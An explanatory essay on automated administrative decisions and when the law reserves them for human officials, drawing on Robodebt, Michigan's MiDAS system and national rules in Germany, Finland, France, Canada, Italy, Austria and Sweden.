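# Keeping decisions with officials when public administration uses automated systems

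## What an automated administrative decision is

An automated administrative decision is a decision about a particular person or firm that a public authority makes partly or wholly by software. Tax assessments, parking fines, student grants and housing benefits are often automated because they come in large numbers and depend on data the state already holds. In decision support, a system scores, recommends or drafts while an official formally decides. In a fully automated decision, no official takes part in the individual case. The Council of Europe's handbook on administrative law, *The Administration and You* (2024), also distinguishes procedures that algorithms support from those that an authority has delegated to them completely.

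Full automation is already routine in some places. Norway's state housing bank, Husbanken, pays an allowance to people with low incomes and high housing costs. At times it issues just over 1.5 million decisions a year, and software alone produces all of them except those on appeal, according to *Endringar i bustøttelova (handsaming av personopplysningar og automatiserte avgjerder)*, a bill the Norwegian government sent to parliament in March 2026.

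Many governments require an official to make some or all decisions about people. Such a rule is called a reservation to officials. To tell whether a procedure complies with one, it helps to know a few legal terms and which steps the software performs.

### Decision, competence, discretion

An administrative decision is a binding act by which a public authority settles the rights or duties of a particular person or firm, for example when a council refuses a building permit. The term excludes speed limits, which apply to everyone who drives on the road, and leaflets on how to apply for a permit, which do not settle anyone's rights or duties. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) has a similar definition, covering individual measures that directly affect "the rights, liberties or interests of persons". The distinction matters because most legal systems let people challenge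 only formal decisions in court.

Competence is the legal power that a statute gives to a named body or official to take a certain kind of decision. For example, the passport office may issue a passport, but it would be unlawful for the tax office to issue one, even if it had good records on the applicant.

An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between several lawful outcomes. For example, a council that may allow a café to put tables on the pavement could lawfully refuse, agree, or agree to four tables until nine in the evening. A bound decision, by contrast, follows from the law once the authority has established the facts. If a statute entitles every parent to a fixed monthly sum for each child under eighteen, an official who has confirmed the child's age and parentage must award that sum.

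A bound decision can still be hard to make. The question of whether two people "live together" may have only one correct answer in a given case, but finding it can require more than checking a register. A single statute often contains both bound and discretionary powers, as in the case that follows.

### A refused housing allowance

Maria Lind, an invented applicant, rents a flat and works part-time. In her country, a household with an income below a ceiling has a right to a monthly allowance, and a formula sets the amount based on rent and income. That part of the decision is bound. The town's housing office also has discretion to pay an allowance to a household above the ceiling if a refusal would cause hardship. When Ms Lind applies in March, the population register still lists her adult son at her address, although he moved out in January.

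At intake, the applicant fills in an online form. Software can check it for gaps and stop it if a field is empty, while an official can ask why the field is empty. The design of the form also matters. *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* (Conticelli, 2026), a comparison of how different countries' laws would treat automated decisions, discusses a hypothetical case modelled on Dutch events. A restaurant owner seeks Covid aid on a government platform, reaches a page saying that she does not qualify, and then can neither correct her application nor submit a new one. In Norway, municipalities keep caseworkers at this stage, and their first task in Husbanken's guidance is to guide applicants.

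The next step is data matching, in which the system looks up Ms Lind in other public registers. In Norway, Husbanken connects its system to the population register, the tax administration, the welfare agency Nav and the student loan fund, among others. The software finds Ms Lind's son, adds his wages to hers and puts the household above the ceiling. It can run this check on every application in the country, but it cannot recognise an outdated entry unless other data contradict it. An official who sees two adults in the register and one on the form can phone to check.

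The same mismatch raises her risk score, which estimates from past cases how likely an application is to involve fraud or error and is not a finding about Ms Lind. Software can rank files by these scores so that officials open the doubtful ones first. How far officials can correct a wrong score varies. In a 2021 investigation of scoring in British councils, the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch found that officers could raise a claimant's score in some circumstances but could not lower one that looked wrong.

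Software can then draft the decision and its reasons, in this case that a household of two has an income above the ceiling. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Pesch 2025) describes the procedure for a building permit. The applicant files standardised documents electronically, the authority feeds them into a system built on a language model, the model drafts a full decision with an explanation, and the competent official issues it as proposed, alters it or issues a different one. The official now checks a decision instead of writing one. Ms Lind's draft does not mention hardship because nobody set up the system to raise that clause, though an official who starts from the file might think of it.

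Before signing, the official can still do everything the law allows, including rejecting the draft, asking for papers and applying the hardship clause. Her participation is meaningful only if she has the information, time and authority to reach a different result. Even then, she may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong.

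The notice goes to Ms Lind's digital mailbox, and the time limit for an appeal starts. Software can send the notice without an official, though an official may be better at explaining it. An automated message can also leave people unsure whether they have received a decision. Conticelli describes a case in Amsterdam in which an authority refused Covid support through a digital form and then, when the applicant objected, denied that this was a formal decision. The district court ruled that it was one and that the applicant could contest it.

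On appeal, Ms Lind sends in her son's new lease. Software can recalculate the allowance at once, but it will repeat the mistake if it uses the same registers. An official can weigh the lease against the register, count the household as one person and, if the income is still too high, consider hardship. The Norwegian parliament, Stortinget, gave applicants for the real allowance a legal right to this manual review in *Lovvedtak 71* (2026).

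### Four kinds of software

Fixed-rule software calculates Ms Lind's allowance. Programmers turn the statute into explicit rules, such as refusing the allowance whenever income exceeds the ceiling, and anyone with access can read and check them. The same data always give the same result.

The risk score comes from machine learning, in which software derives patterns from past cases instead of following a rule that someone wrote. A developer may be able to show that the scores are right more often than chance but not be able to state a rule that produced a particular score.

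A language model, the type of system that drafts the refusal, also learns from data, in this case large amounts of text. Pesch distinguishes two ways to use one. In the first, another component, such as a fixed-rule program, determines the outcome and the model only writes the text around it. In the second, the model writes the whole decision freely and so determines the outcome too. The refusal letters might look identical in both cases.

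An agent is a language model that uses other tools to carry out several steps towards a goal. In Ms Lind's case it might query the registers, write to her for a missing payslip, draft the refusal and send it, working out the order as it goes. If an official approves only the final letter, she also approves choices she never saw, such as relying on the population register. Oversight rules written for systems that make one recommendation at a time are poorly suited to agents.

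The law draws few distinctions between these types. In almost all the countries that Conticelli compares, the legal concern was the absence of a person, not whether a program followed fixed rules or learned from data. The type of software still matters indirectly. Catalonia and Andalusia, two Spanish regions, allow full automation only for decisions without discretion, which are the decisions suited to fixed rules. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not cover programs that only execute rules written by people. The calculation of Ms Lind's allowance could therefore fall outside the Act, while the model that scored her falls within it.

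### Between the official and the system

Between an official who decides alone and a system that decides alone lie several intermediate grades.

| Grade | What the system does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| The official decides alone | Stores the file | Establishes the facts, decides, writes the reasons |
| The system selects cases | Ranks or flags files | Examines the file afresh and decides |
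| The system proposes | Supplies a recommendation or draft | Accepts, changes or rejects it |
| The system decides some cases | Issues the clear ones, often approvals | Decides the rest |
| The system decides alone | Issues every decision | Steps in only on appeal |

Norway's housing allowance belongs in the last row. The bank recalculates entitlements every month by a formula without discretion, which is why it makes so many decisions. Municipal caseworkers make the discretionary judgements beforehand, or officials make them afterwards on appeal, for example on whether someone staying in an institution should still receive the allowance. The bank had long automated these decisions without the specific legal basis that data protection law requires. Stortinget voted to supply one on 5 June 2026 and left the government to decide when the act takes effect.

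The second row covers Housing Benefit in Britain, a different scheme with a similar purpose. Local councils run it, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the national benefits ministry, sends them a monthly file with a risk score for every live claim. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) lets councils use local knowledge to choose which claims to review first, rather than follow the order of the scores. In a review, the council goes through the whole claim and seeks evidence from the claimant.

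The ministry's system for advances is harder to classify. An advance is an early payment to someone waiting for a first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The ministry paid 1.4 million advances in the financial year 2024/25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes a machine-learned model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an official, mixed with others from a control group. The official does not see the score or know that the model sent the file, which is a sensible precaution against officials just following the model. The ministry rates the model as about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample.

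According to the record, a human makes all payment decisions, but the record also compares the waiting time for flagged requests with the time for requests "that are approved automatically". Both statements can be true only if the first refers to the requests that reach an official. On that reading the system belongs in the fourth row, because a human is involved in every refusal while many approvals are automatic. A single label such as "human decision" therefore does not describe the system. This division of work seems reasonable, since a wrong refusal hurts the applicant more than a wrong approval does.

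### What a signature leaves open

Ms Lind's refusal could carry an official's name under any of the first four grades, and she would have no way to tell which one applied. The official might have spent forty minutes on her file and called her about the son, or might have approved the draft refusal along with thirty others in one morning.

In the second invented case in Conticelli, a local authority with discretion over a licence for a newspaper kiosk asks an AI system for an opinion, then refuses the applicant on the ground that a licence would be contrary to the public interest. The authority gives no further explanation, and its reasons rest solely on the system's recommendation. An official body issued the refusal, but it is hard to find anything that body contributed to it.

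People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute an official's decision to a machine. The British campaign group Foxglove suspected that an algorithm was singling out disabled people for benefit fraud investigations, and it forced the DWP to disclose how the system worked. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and apparently decided the claims themselves.

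Internal files can also be misleading. When a council reviews a Housing Benefit claim under the accuracy scheme, DWP tells it to log the review as a "High Risk Score Case Referral", even if the council found the case another way. An auditor who counted those entries would overstate the score's influence.

To place a decision in the table, one needs to know what the official saw, how long she had, whether she could depart from the proposal and how often officials in her position do. The record on Universal Credit advances is good on what the official saw, but DWP withheld the frequency and scale of the model's use under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act.

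## Why governments reserve decisions for officials

Reserving decisions for officials costs money and slows decisions down, so it needs a justification. The usual justifications concern legal power, accountability, attention to the individual case, the right to a hearing, dignity and control over coercion. Some support involving an official in every case. Others support giving the affected person access to an official on request, for example on appeal. Others justify only a requirement for a responsible authority, meaning a public body that runs the system, answers for its decisions and can correct them.

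### Legal power and answerability

The argument from legal power supports requiring a clear legal basis and a responsible authority, but not an official in every case. Its premises are that an authority may bind people only if a statute gives it competence, that the statute names a body or an office-holder, and that a program is neither. These premises would require an official for every decision only if a body could not act through a program, and Norway's housing bank does so every month. A parliament can also authorise automation expressly, as Norway's parliament did for the housing allowance.

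The case for keeping decisions with officials is stronger where the law grants discretion. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, argue in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that legislatures entrust broad powers to agencies because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances. An agency that leaves such choices to software gives up the expertise and adaptability that justified those powers. This is a reason to have an official decide wherever the law leaves a real choice, and it also counts against the kiosk refusal described earlier.

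One argument for reserving decisions for officials is that people who hold public power must be open to blame, discipline and removal, and nobody can discipline a program. Both premises seem essentially right to me, but they require only that a person answer for the system, and that could be the head of the agency. An official who signs thirty drafts in a morning is easy to identify but has little control over the results. Blaming her might even protect the people who bought and configured the software.

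Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes whether outsiders can understand the reasons and evidence behind a decision from whether they can identify who is responsible for it. A signature tends to blur this distinction because it identifies someone without explaining the decision. Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, also base the case for human-led authority on democratic legitimacy and accountability. They accept full automation under strict conditions, including a legal basis that sets its scope and the criteria for decisions.

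### The individual case and the hearing

Lawmakers write rules in advance for the cases they expect. When a person's circumstances are different, an official who reads the file can notice and ask about them. The hardship clause that Maria Lind's draft refusal left out exists for such cases. This is a good argument for having an official decide every case where the law grants discretion and the result would go against the applicant.

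The argument is weaker for bound decisions, because most differences between applicants' lives are legally irrelevant. In these cases an official mainly catches errors of fact, such as the outdated entry for Ms Lind's son. The argument also assumes that the official has time to consider each case. A caseworker with a long queue sorts people into types too, and a machine-learned model may use more features of a case than she does.

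Before the state takes something from a person, it should give her a hearing, which means telling her the case against her, considering her answer and giving reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities explain them intelligibly. Software can provide some of this explanation. A fixed-rule program can print its whole calculation, which is more detail than many refusal letters give.

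Software is much worse at considering an answer that the form's designers did not anticipate. This is a reason to let people ask for an official to consider their case before a loss takes effect. It does not justify requiring an official when nobody objects, especially when the authority grants everything the applicant asked for. However, a right to ask for an official works best for people who understand the decision and feel able to challenge it.

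### Dignity and coercion

The argument from dignity holds that the state should treat people as persons who can understand and respond, not as entries in a dataset, and that a fully automated decision on a serious matter fails to do so. The second premise is doubtful as a general claim. A caseworker who never opens the file treats the applicant no better, and some people would rather not explain their poverty to a stranger. Nešpor and colleagues cite a study by Natali Helberger and others in which certain age groups considered automated decisions fairer than human ones.

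For most decisions, dignity supports involving an official when the person affected asks for one, since that leaves the choice with them. The case for always involving an official is stronger for the gravest interventions, such as taking a child into care. A family might reasonably expect someone in authority to have considered their situation and to be prepared to defend the decision to them.

The last argument concerns coercion. States can seize money and lock people up, and democracies tolerate this because citizens control those who do it. Officials are citizens themselves and can hesitate, object or resign when given a bad instruction, whereas a program applies it to everyone at once. This supports involving an official before a seizure or a sanction, but has little bearing on who should do the calculations. Officials' freedom to hesitate also delays lawful payments and allows them to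 play favourites. Whether they actually stop bad instructions is an empirical question, and two well-documented failures provide evidence on it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for the system Australia's government used to claim money back from current and former welfare recipients between July 2015 and November 2019. For years before that, the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings recipients declared with those employers reported to the tax office. Compliance officers then reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply pay details.

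Under the new scheme, the department sent the recipient a letter asking her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply or could not disprove the tax office's figure, the software calculated a debt by income averaging.

Suppose a student, Daniel Reid, earned A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December. He then earned nothing from January to June, when he claimed a benefit and truthfully declared no income. His employer reported A$13,000 for the tax year. The software divides that sum by 26 fortnights and attributes A$500 to each, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. Under a simplified version of the real rules, he can earn A$150 a fortnight before the benefit falls by 50 cents for each further dollar, so he appears to have been overpaid A$175 in each of those 13 fortnights. The department demands A$2,275 plus a 10 per cent penalty, although he owes nothing.

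Averaging income works only for people with the same pay every fortnight, and many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. It also conflicted with the Social Security Act, which based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

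Catherine Holmes led a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Her overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), traces the scheme to a search for budget savings. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A note to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary.

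Much of the design made it hard for recipients to respond. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online, and it asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

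Holmes also described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people she had referred. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues during work on the cabinet proposal, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the government's complaints watchdog, in 2017. The commission classed both as serious corrupt conduct and found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It referred neither official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

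In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million in compensation and legal costs, on top of refunds. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024 and then agreed a new settlement with the government, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides a further A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

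Involving an official might not have prevented all this. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) records the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase. Under the old procedure, an official would probably have asked Mr Reid's employer when he worked. But in 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on the same tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. Later it hired many temporary workers to handle enquiries, but averaging continued.

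The formula made the debts unlawful, whoever applied it, and the absence of officials greatly increased their number. The government planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years, which would have taken staff about 43 years at the old pace. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. This partly supports the idea that officials act as a brake, but more because their numbers are limited than because their consciences stop them. The lawyers who objected in 2014 did not stop the scheme, because other officials kept their advice from cabinet.

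The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review, plain-language notices, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions and called for more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. It did not recommend an official in every case, but in effect its proposals would make an authority responsible for decisions and give people access to an official on request.

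### MiDAS

The absence of an official mattered more in Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and penalise benefit fraud. The software searched for discrepancies in the records of current claimants and people who had claimed in the previous six years, then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question, quoted in the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, was whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

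The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from a first review of 22,427 fraud findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them turned out not to be fraud. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers the final review, of 62,784 findings that the claimants had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of them. It had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator and reversed 44 per cent of those. Overall, it reversed about 70 per cent.

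The gap between the 85 and 44 per cent error rates is only a rough measure of what an official adds, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. The investigators also made many mistakes, and no court would accept a procedure that gets 44 per cent of fraud findings wrong.

Much of the error in cases involving staff came from a rule for averaging wages. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, states that the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter to show that she had worked in weeks for which she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed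 this practice, which closely resembles Robodebt's. Excluding those reversals lowers the reversal rate for cases with staff involvement from 47.5 to about 13 per cent. Some of the claimants whose wages were averaged may still have broken the rules, since the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

The 85 per cent has a different explanation. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An overpayment can be established by arithmetic, but fraud depends on what the person knew and intended. A questionnaire is a poor way to find that out, and a failure to answer it is even weaker evidence. The lack of an official was one cause of these wrong findings, because nobody made the judgement about the person that the law required.

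The agency also took money before it had properly heard the people concerned. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two cases. The agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but it took his tax refund anyway and declared its findings void three months later. Teddy Broe missed his notices because the agency sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The court held that, if the allegations were true, the men could claim damages for a breach of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes someone's property. The state settled for $20 million, with final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

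### The case for automated decisions

Steve Gray, a law professor who represented unemployed people in Michigan, criticised MiDAS but told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could be good because computers are more consistent and cheaper. Michigan's record shows why he might think so. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, but in the year to September 2016 judges still reversed or changed its decisions in 41 per cent of appeals. Appealed decisions are not a representative sample, and claimants often bring new facts to appeals, but the figure gives little reason to think that officials had solved the problem. Officials also took part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters.

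Two officials may treat identical applicants differently, and the same official may do so on different days. Some officials are biased against particular groups, which is hard to prove from individual files. Software is easier to test. An auditor can run ten thousand old cases through it, change only the applicant's nationality and see how many results change, which is impossible with a caseworker.

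In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that American agencies could use machine learning within existing administrative and constitutional law, provided that officials choose the goals and supervise the results. American courts assess a procedure partly by its risk of error, so there is a legal as well as a practical argument for using a more accurate system.

Aziz Huq, another American law professor, went further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examined four possible foundations for such a right: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual treatment, and harmful side effects on others. He concluded that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, and argued that people would usually be better off with an enforceable right to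 a "well-calibrated machine decision".

In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, the predicted outcome occurs for about 70 per cent of the people who score 70 per cent. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, for machine decisions that meet legal standards on fair procedure, privacy and discrimination. His proposal addresses the two failures above well. Michigan could have checked a few hundred findings and discovered within weeks that most of them could not be upheld. A right to a human decision would not have helped Australians in the manual version of Robodebt.

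The proposal works less well where there is no outcome to check against. Whether Ms Lind's son lives with her is a matter of fact, but whether refusing her would cause enough hardship to justify an exception is a judgement, and no dataset of past cases contains the correct answer. Good calibration also doesn't help someone who knows that her own case was decided wrongly. She still needs a person who can correct her file, though a legal system could grant both rights.

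### Replies to the defence of automation

Citron had identified a different danger in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers who translate a statute into code can change its meaning without any vote, consultation or announcement. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers had encoded more than nine hundred incorrect rules. Her remedies included testing the software, keeping an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and requiring officials at hearings to explain how far they relied on a computer. Because these are mostly duties on the authority, her position is closer to Huq's than the titles suggest, although she puts more weight on the hearing.

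Calo and Citron's later argument is harder for defenders of automation to answer because it does not depend on error rates. Abiri develops it, arguing that accuracy does not give anyone the authority to decide, and that people also ask whether those in power follow rules they recognise, give reasons they can understand and allow challenges. He had already argued in 2025 that an opaque system lacks legitimacy however accurate it is.

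Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that power is rightful, which limits what his argument can prove. The survey cited by Nešpor and colleagues indicates that some groups regard automated decisions as fairer than human ones, so automation may be legitimate in their eyes. Abiri's remedies are accordingly modest, and none requires an official at the first stage. He proposes that authorities publish stable principles for their systems, send plain-language letters for serious decisions and offer an impartial second look.

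Caputo doubts that automation has to weaken accountability. He points out that human administration is already hard to follow. A recent change to a single number in an American air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. AI could help courts and citizens question records of that size. He would require agencies to keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and have judges defer to agencies that audit their systems properly.

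Robodebt shows the risk of relying on audits alone. The Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the scheme's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Officials had given him a false account of the legal advice. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who heard appeals from individual recipients, set debts aside because averaging could not prove what a person had actually earned. The department corrected those people's debts, did not appeal the decisions and went on using the formula for everyone else.

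## Which decisions the law keeps from being fully automated

An agency that wants to automate a procedure has to know in advance which cases it must leave to officials, but most countries have no general statute that settles this. Della Cananea (2026) compared European and other legal systems in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards* and found that no country had a fundamental objection to automated decisions and that there was a strong tendency to rely on soft law, or non-binding guidance.

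Legislators who have limited automated decisions have done so in different ways. Germany, South Korea and Finland base their limits on how much judgement a case needs, and Canada on how serious the consequences are. France restricts a type of software. Italy generally reserves decisions to people when a public body uses AI, while Sweden generally allows automation.

### Discretion in Germany, South Korea and Finland

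Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue an administrative decision "entirely by automatic equipment" if a legal provision permits this and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment" (text from Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An authority has a margin of assessment when the courts leave it the last word on whether a vague term fits a case. German courts accept this in only a few fields, such as the marking of examinations. The section has applied since 1 January 2017, and the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling trace it to a law modernising tax procedure.

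Another provision has to permit full automation. One example is *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, published by Gesetze Bayern, which lets the regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically and repeats the exclusion of discretion and margins of assessment. The fee is a flat sum per home, so the software usually has little to calculate.

Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, reports that most German states have since adopted section 35a. A bill in the Baden-Württemberg state parliament paired it with a duty also found in the federal act. Under this duty, an authority that uses automatic equipment must consider relevant facts the applicant has stated that the automatic procedure would not find.

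Tax law and social law apply a looser test. They allow a fully automated decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and Guckelberger points out that the administration has discretion over whether to automate at all. Under section 155(4) of the tax code, there is such a reason if, for example, the taxpayer has filled in the field of the return for remarks that a person should read. Section 88 lets tax offices sort returns with risk software, but officials must examine the returns it flags and a random sample of the others, and they must be able to select further returns themselves.

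Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code is the social-law counterpart to section 35a. Section 20 of that book, in the federal employment agency's edition (Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X*), requires the authority to consider every circumstance that matters to the individual case, including those in the person's favour. An unusual fact can therefore lead to an official handling the case even when the law leaves no choice about the outcome. Section 35a has no equivalent rule, apart from the duty to consider what the applicant has stated.

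South Korea adopted a rule similar to section 35a in its General Act on Public Administration of 2021. Under Article 20, an agency may issue a decision "by a fully automated system (including a system that applies artificial intelligence technology)" if a statute provides for it, but not if the decision involves discretion. The article does not mention vague terms.

Since 1 May 2023, Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority decide a matter automatically if the authority has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration. If something does, software may still issue the decision once an official has assessed that part. People must write the processing rules beforehand, which excludes systems that derive their rules from data. Anyone who receives an automated decision must also be able to request a correction free of charge and have a person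 deal with the request, unless the decision gave them what they asked for.

### Software that revises its own rules

In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law, not yet in effect, that would let public bodies base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The senators who challenged the law argued that nobody could know in advance which rules a self-learning algorithm would apply, so the administration would be giving up its power to set them.

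The council upheld the law, mainly because the authority has to define the rules and criteria beforehand. It relied on several safeguards. The decision must disclose that an algorithm was used, the algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health records, and an algorithm alone may not decide an administrative appeal. The authority must also understand and control the system, including any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person clearly and in detail how the system handled her case.

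The council concluded from this duty to explain that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on "algorithms capable of revising by themselves the rules they apply" without controlling and validating them itself.

This does not exclude a model that a developer trains once on past cases and that the authority then tests, approves and leaves unchanged, because such a model does not revise its rules while in use. It could still fail the duty to explain, because machine-learned scores can be opaque. A language model that a supplier updates remotely is a harder case, because the model does not revise itself but its behaviour changes without the authority's approval. The council's reasoning applies to that situation more clearly than its wording does.

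### Seriousness in Canada

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments. It is a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the civil service, so a claimant cannot rely on it as easily as on a statute. It sorts systems into four impact levels by their effects on people's rights, well-being and economic interests, and on the environment, from Level I, where the effects are typically brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without an official. At Levels III and IV, "the final decision must be made by a human".

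A department finds its level by filling in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some questions earn risk points, for example for decisions that are hard to reverse, for clients who are particularly vulnerable and for the use of personal data. Others earn mitigation points for precautions such as consulting lawyers, testing for bias and setting up an appeal process. The calculation then has three steps:

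1. The department adds up its risk points. This is the raw score.
2. If it has earned at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, it takes 15 per cent off the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
3. It divides the result by the maximum number of risk points. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, up to 50 per cent Level II, up to 75 per cent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a questionnaire has a maximum of 200 risk points and a benefits system scores 112. That is 56 per cent, which puts the system in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department has taken enough precautions, the score falls to 95.2 points, or 47.6 per cent, which puts the system in Level II, where its decisions may be fully automated.

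Precautions can move a system across the 50 per cent line in this way if its raw score is above 50 per cent but not above about 58.8 per cent (50 divided by 0.85). This makes some sense, since a department that tests its system properly will probably make fewer wrong decisions. But a wrong decision harms the person who receives it just as much, and the department has replaced an official with precautions that she may never hear about.

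Chinese law also considers how a decision affects the person, but does not score the effect. De Bellis reports in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, a study of eleven legal systems, that Chinese law forbids authorities to base burdensome decisions on technology alone, without human oversight. An authority that uses electronic monitoring equipment to gather evidence of an offence must also put the equipment through a legal and technical review.

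### General rules in Italy, Austria and Sweden

Under Article 14 of Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, the use of AI in public administration must be "instrumental and supportive of administrative activities" and must respect the "decision-making power of the person who remains solely responsible" for the measures and procedures concerned (translated by Galetta and D'Ancona, *Italy*, 2026). Galetta and D'Ancona think this codifies a principle that Italian administrative courts had already developed, under which a decision may not rest on an algorithm alone.

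The same law is more explicit about other professions. Article 7 always leaves medical decisions to medical professionals. Under Article 15, only the judge may interpret and apply the law, weigh the evidence and issue rulings. Article 14 contains no such sentence about officials, and it does not specify what the responsible person must do before signing.

Article 14 also doesn't cover fixed-rule programs, because the law adopts the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Such programs already take some decisions in Italy. The Highway Code allows the automatic detection of several traffic violations, and when someone notifies the authorities of a new business, software can check the notice and issue the receipt. The Public Contracts Code of 2023 directs authorities to evaluate tenders automatically where possible and permits them to use AI, but a person must be able to check the result.

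Austria currently has a stricter rule. An official must approve every written decision under the General Administrative Procedure Act, even when a computer produces thousands of them, and a decision without this approval has no legal effect. Special statutes make exceptions, such as for the broadcasting contribution.

A ministerial draft would replace this with a general power to automate. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen* on the draft, the highest authority in each field would issue a regulation listing the matters suited to full automation. The authority would have to consider how complicated the facts and legal questions are and what the technology can do. People could opt out at the start of a procedure or object to an automated decision afterwards. An objection would cancel the decision and oblige an official to decide.

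Sweden went further in section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in July 2018. An authority's decision can be made by "an official alone or by several jointly or automatically". The sentence sets no conditions about discretion, software or the seriousness of the decision, and agencies no longer need a separate provision for each field. An authority must still investigate a case as far as its nature requires and give reasons for its decision, and EU data protection law adds a right to human involvement. Because the absence of an official does not in itself breach the act, a person challenging an automated decision usually has to argue that it was wrong or badly prepared.

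Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, notes that Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 sets conditions for automated action but does not mention discretion. He infers that authorities may automate discretionary decisions. The government's Digital Rights Charter would require a statute to authorise such automation, but the charter is not binding.

### Khabrieva's three rules

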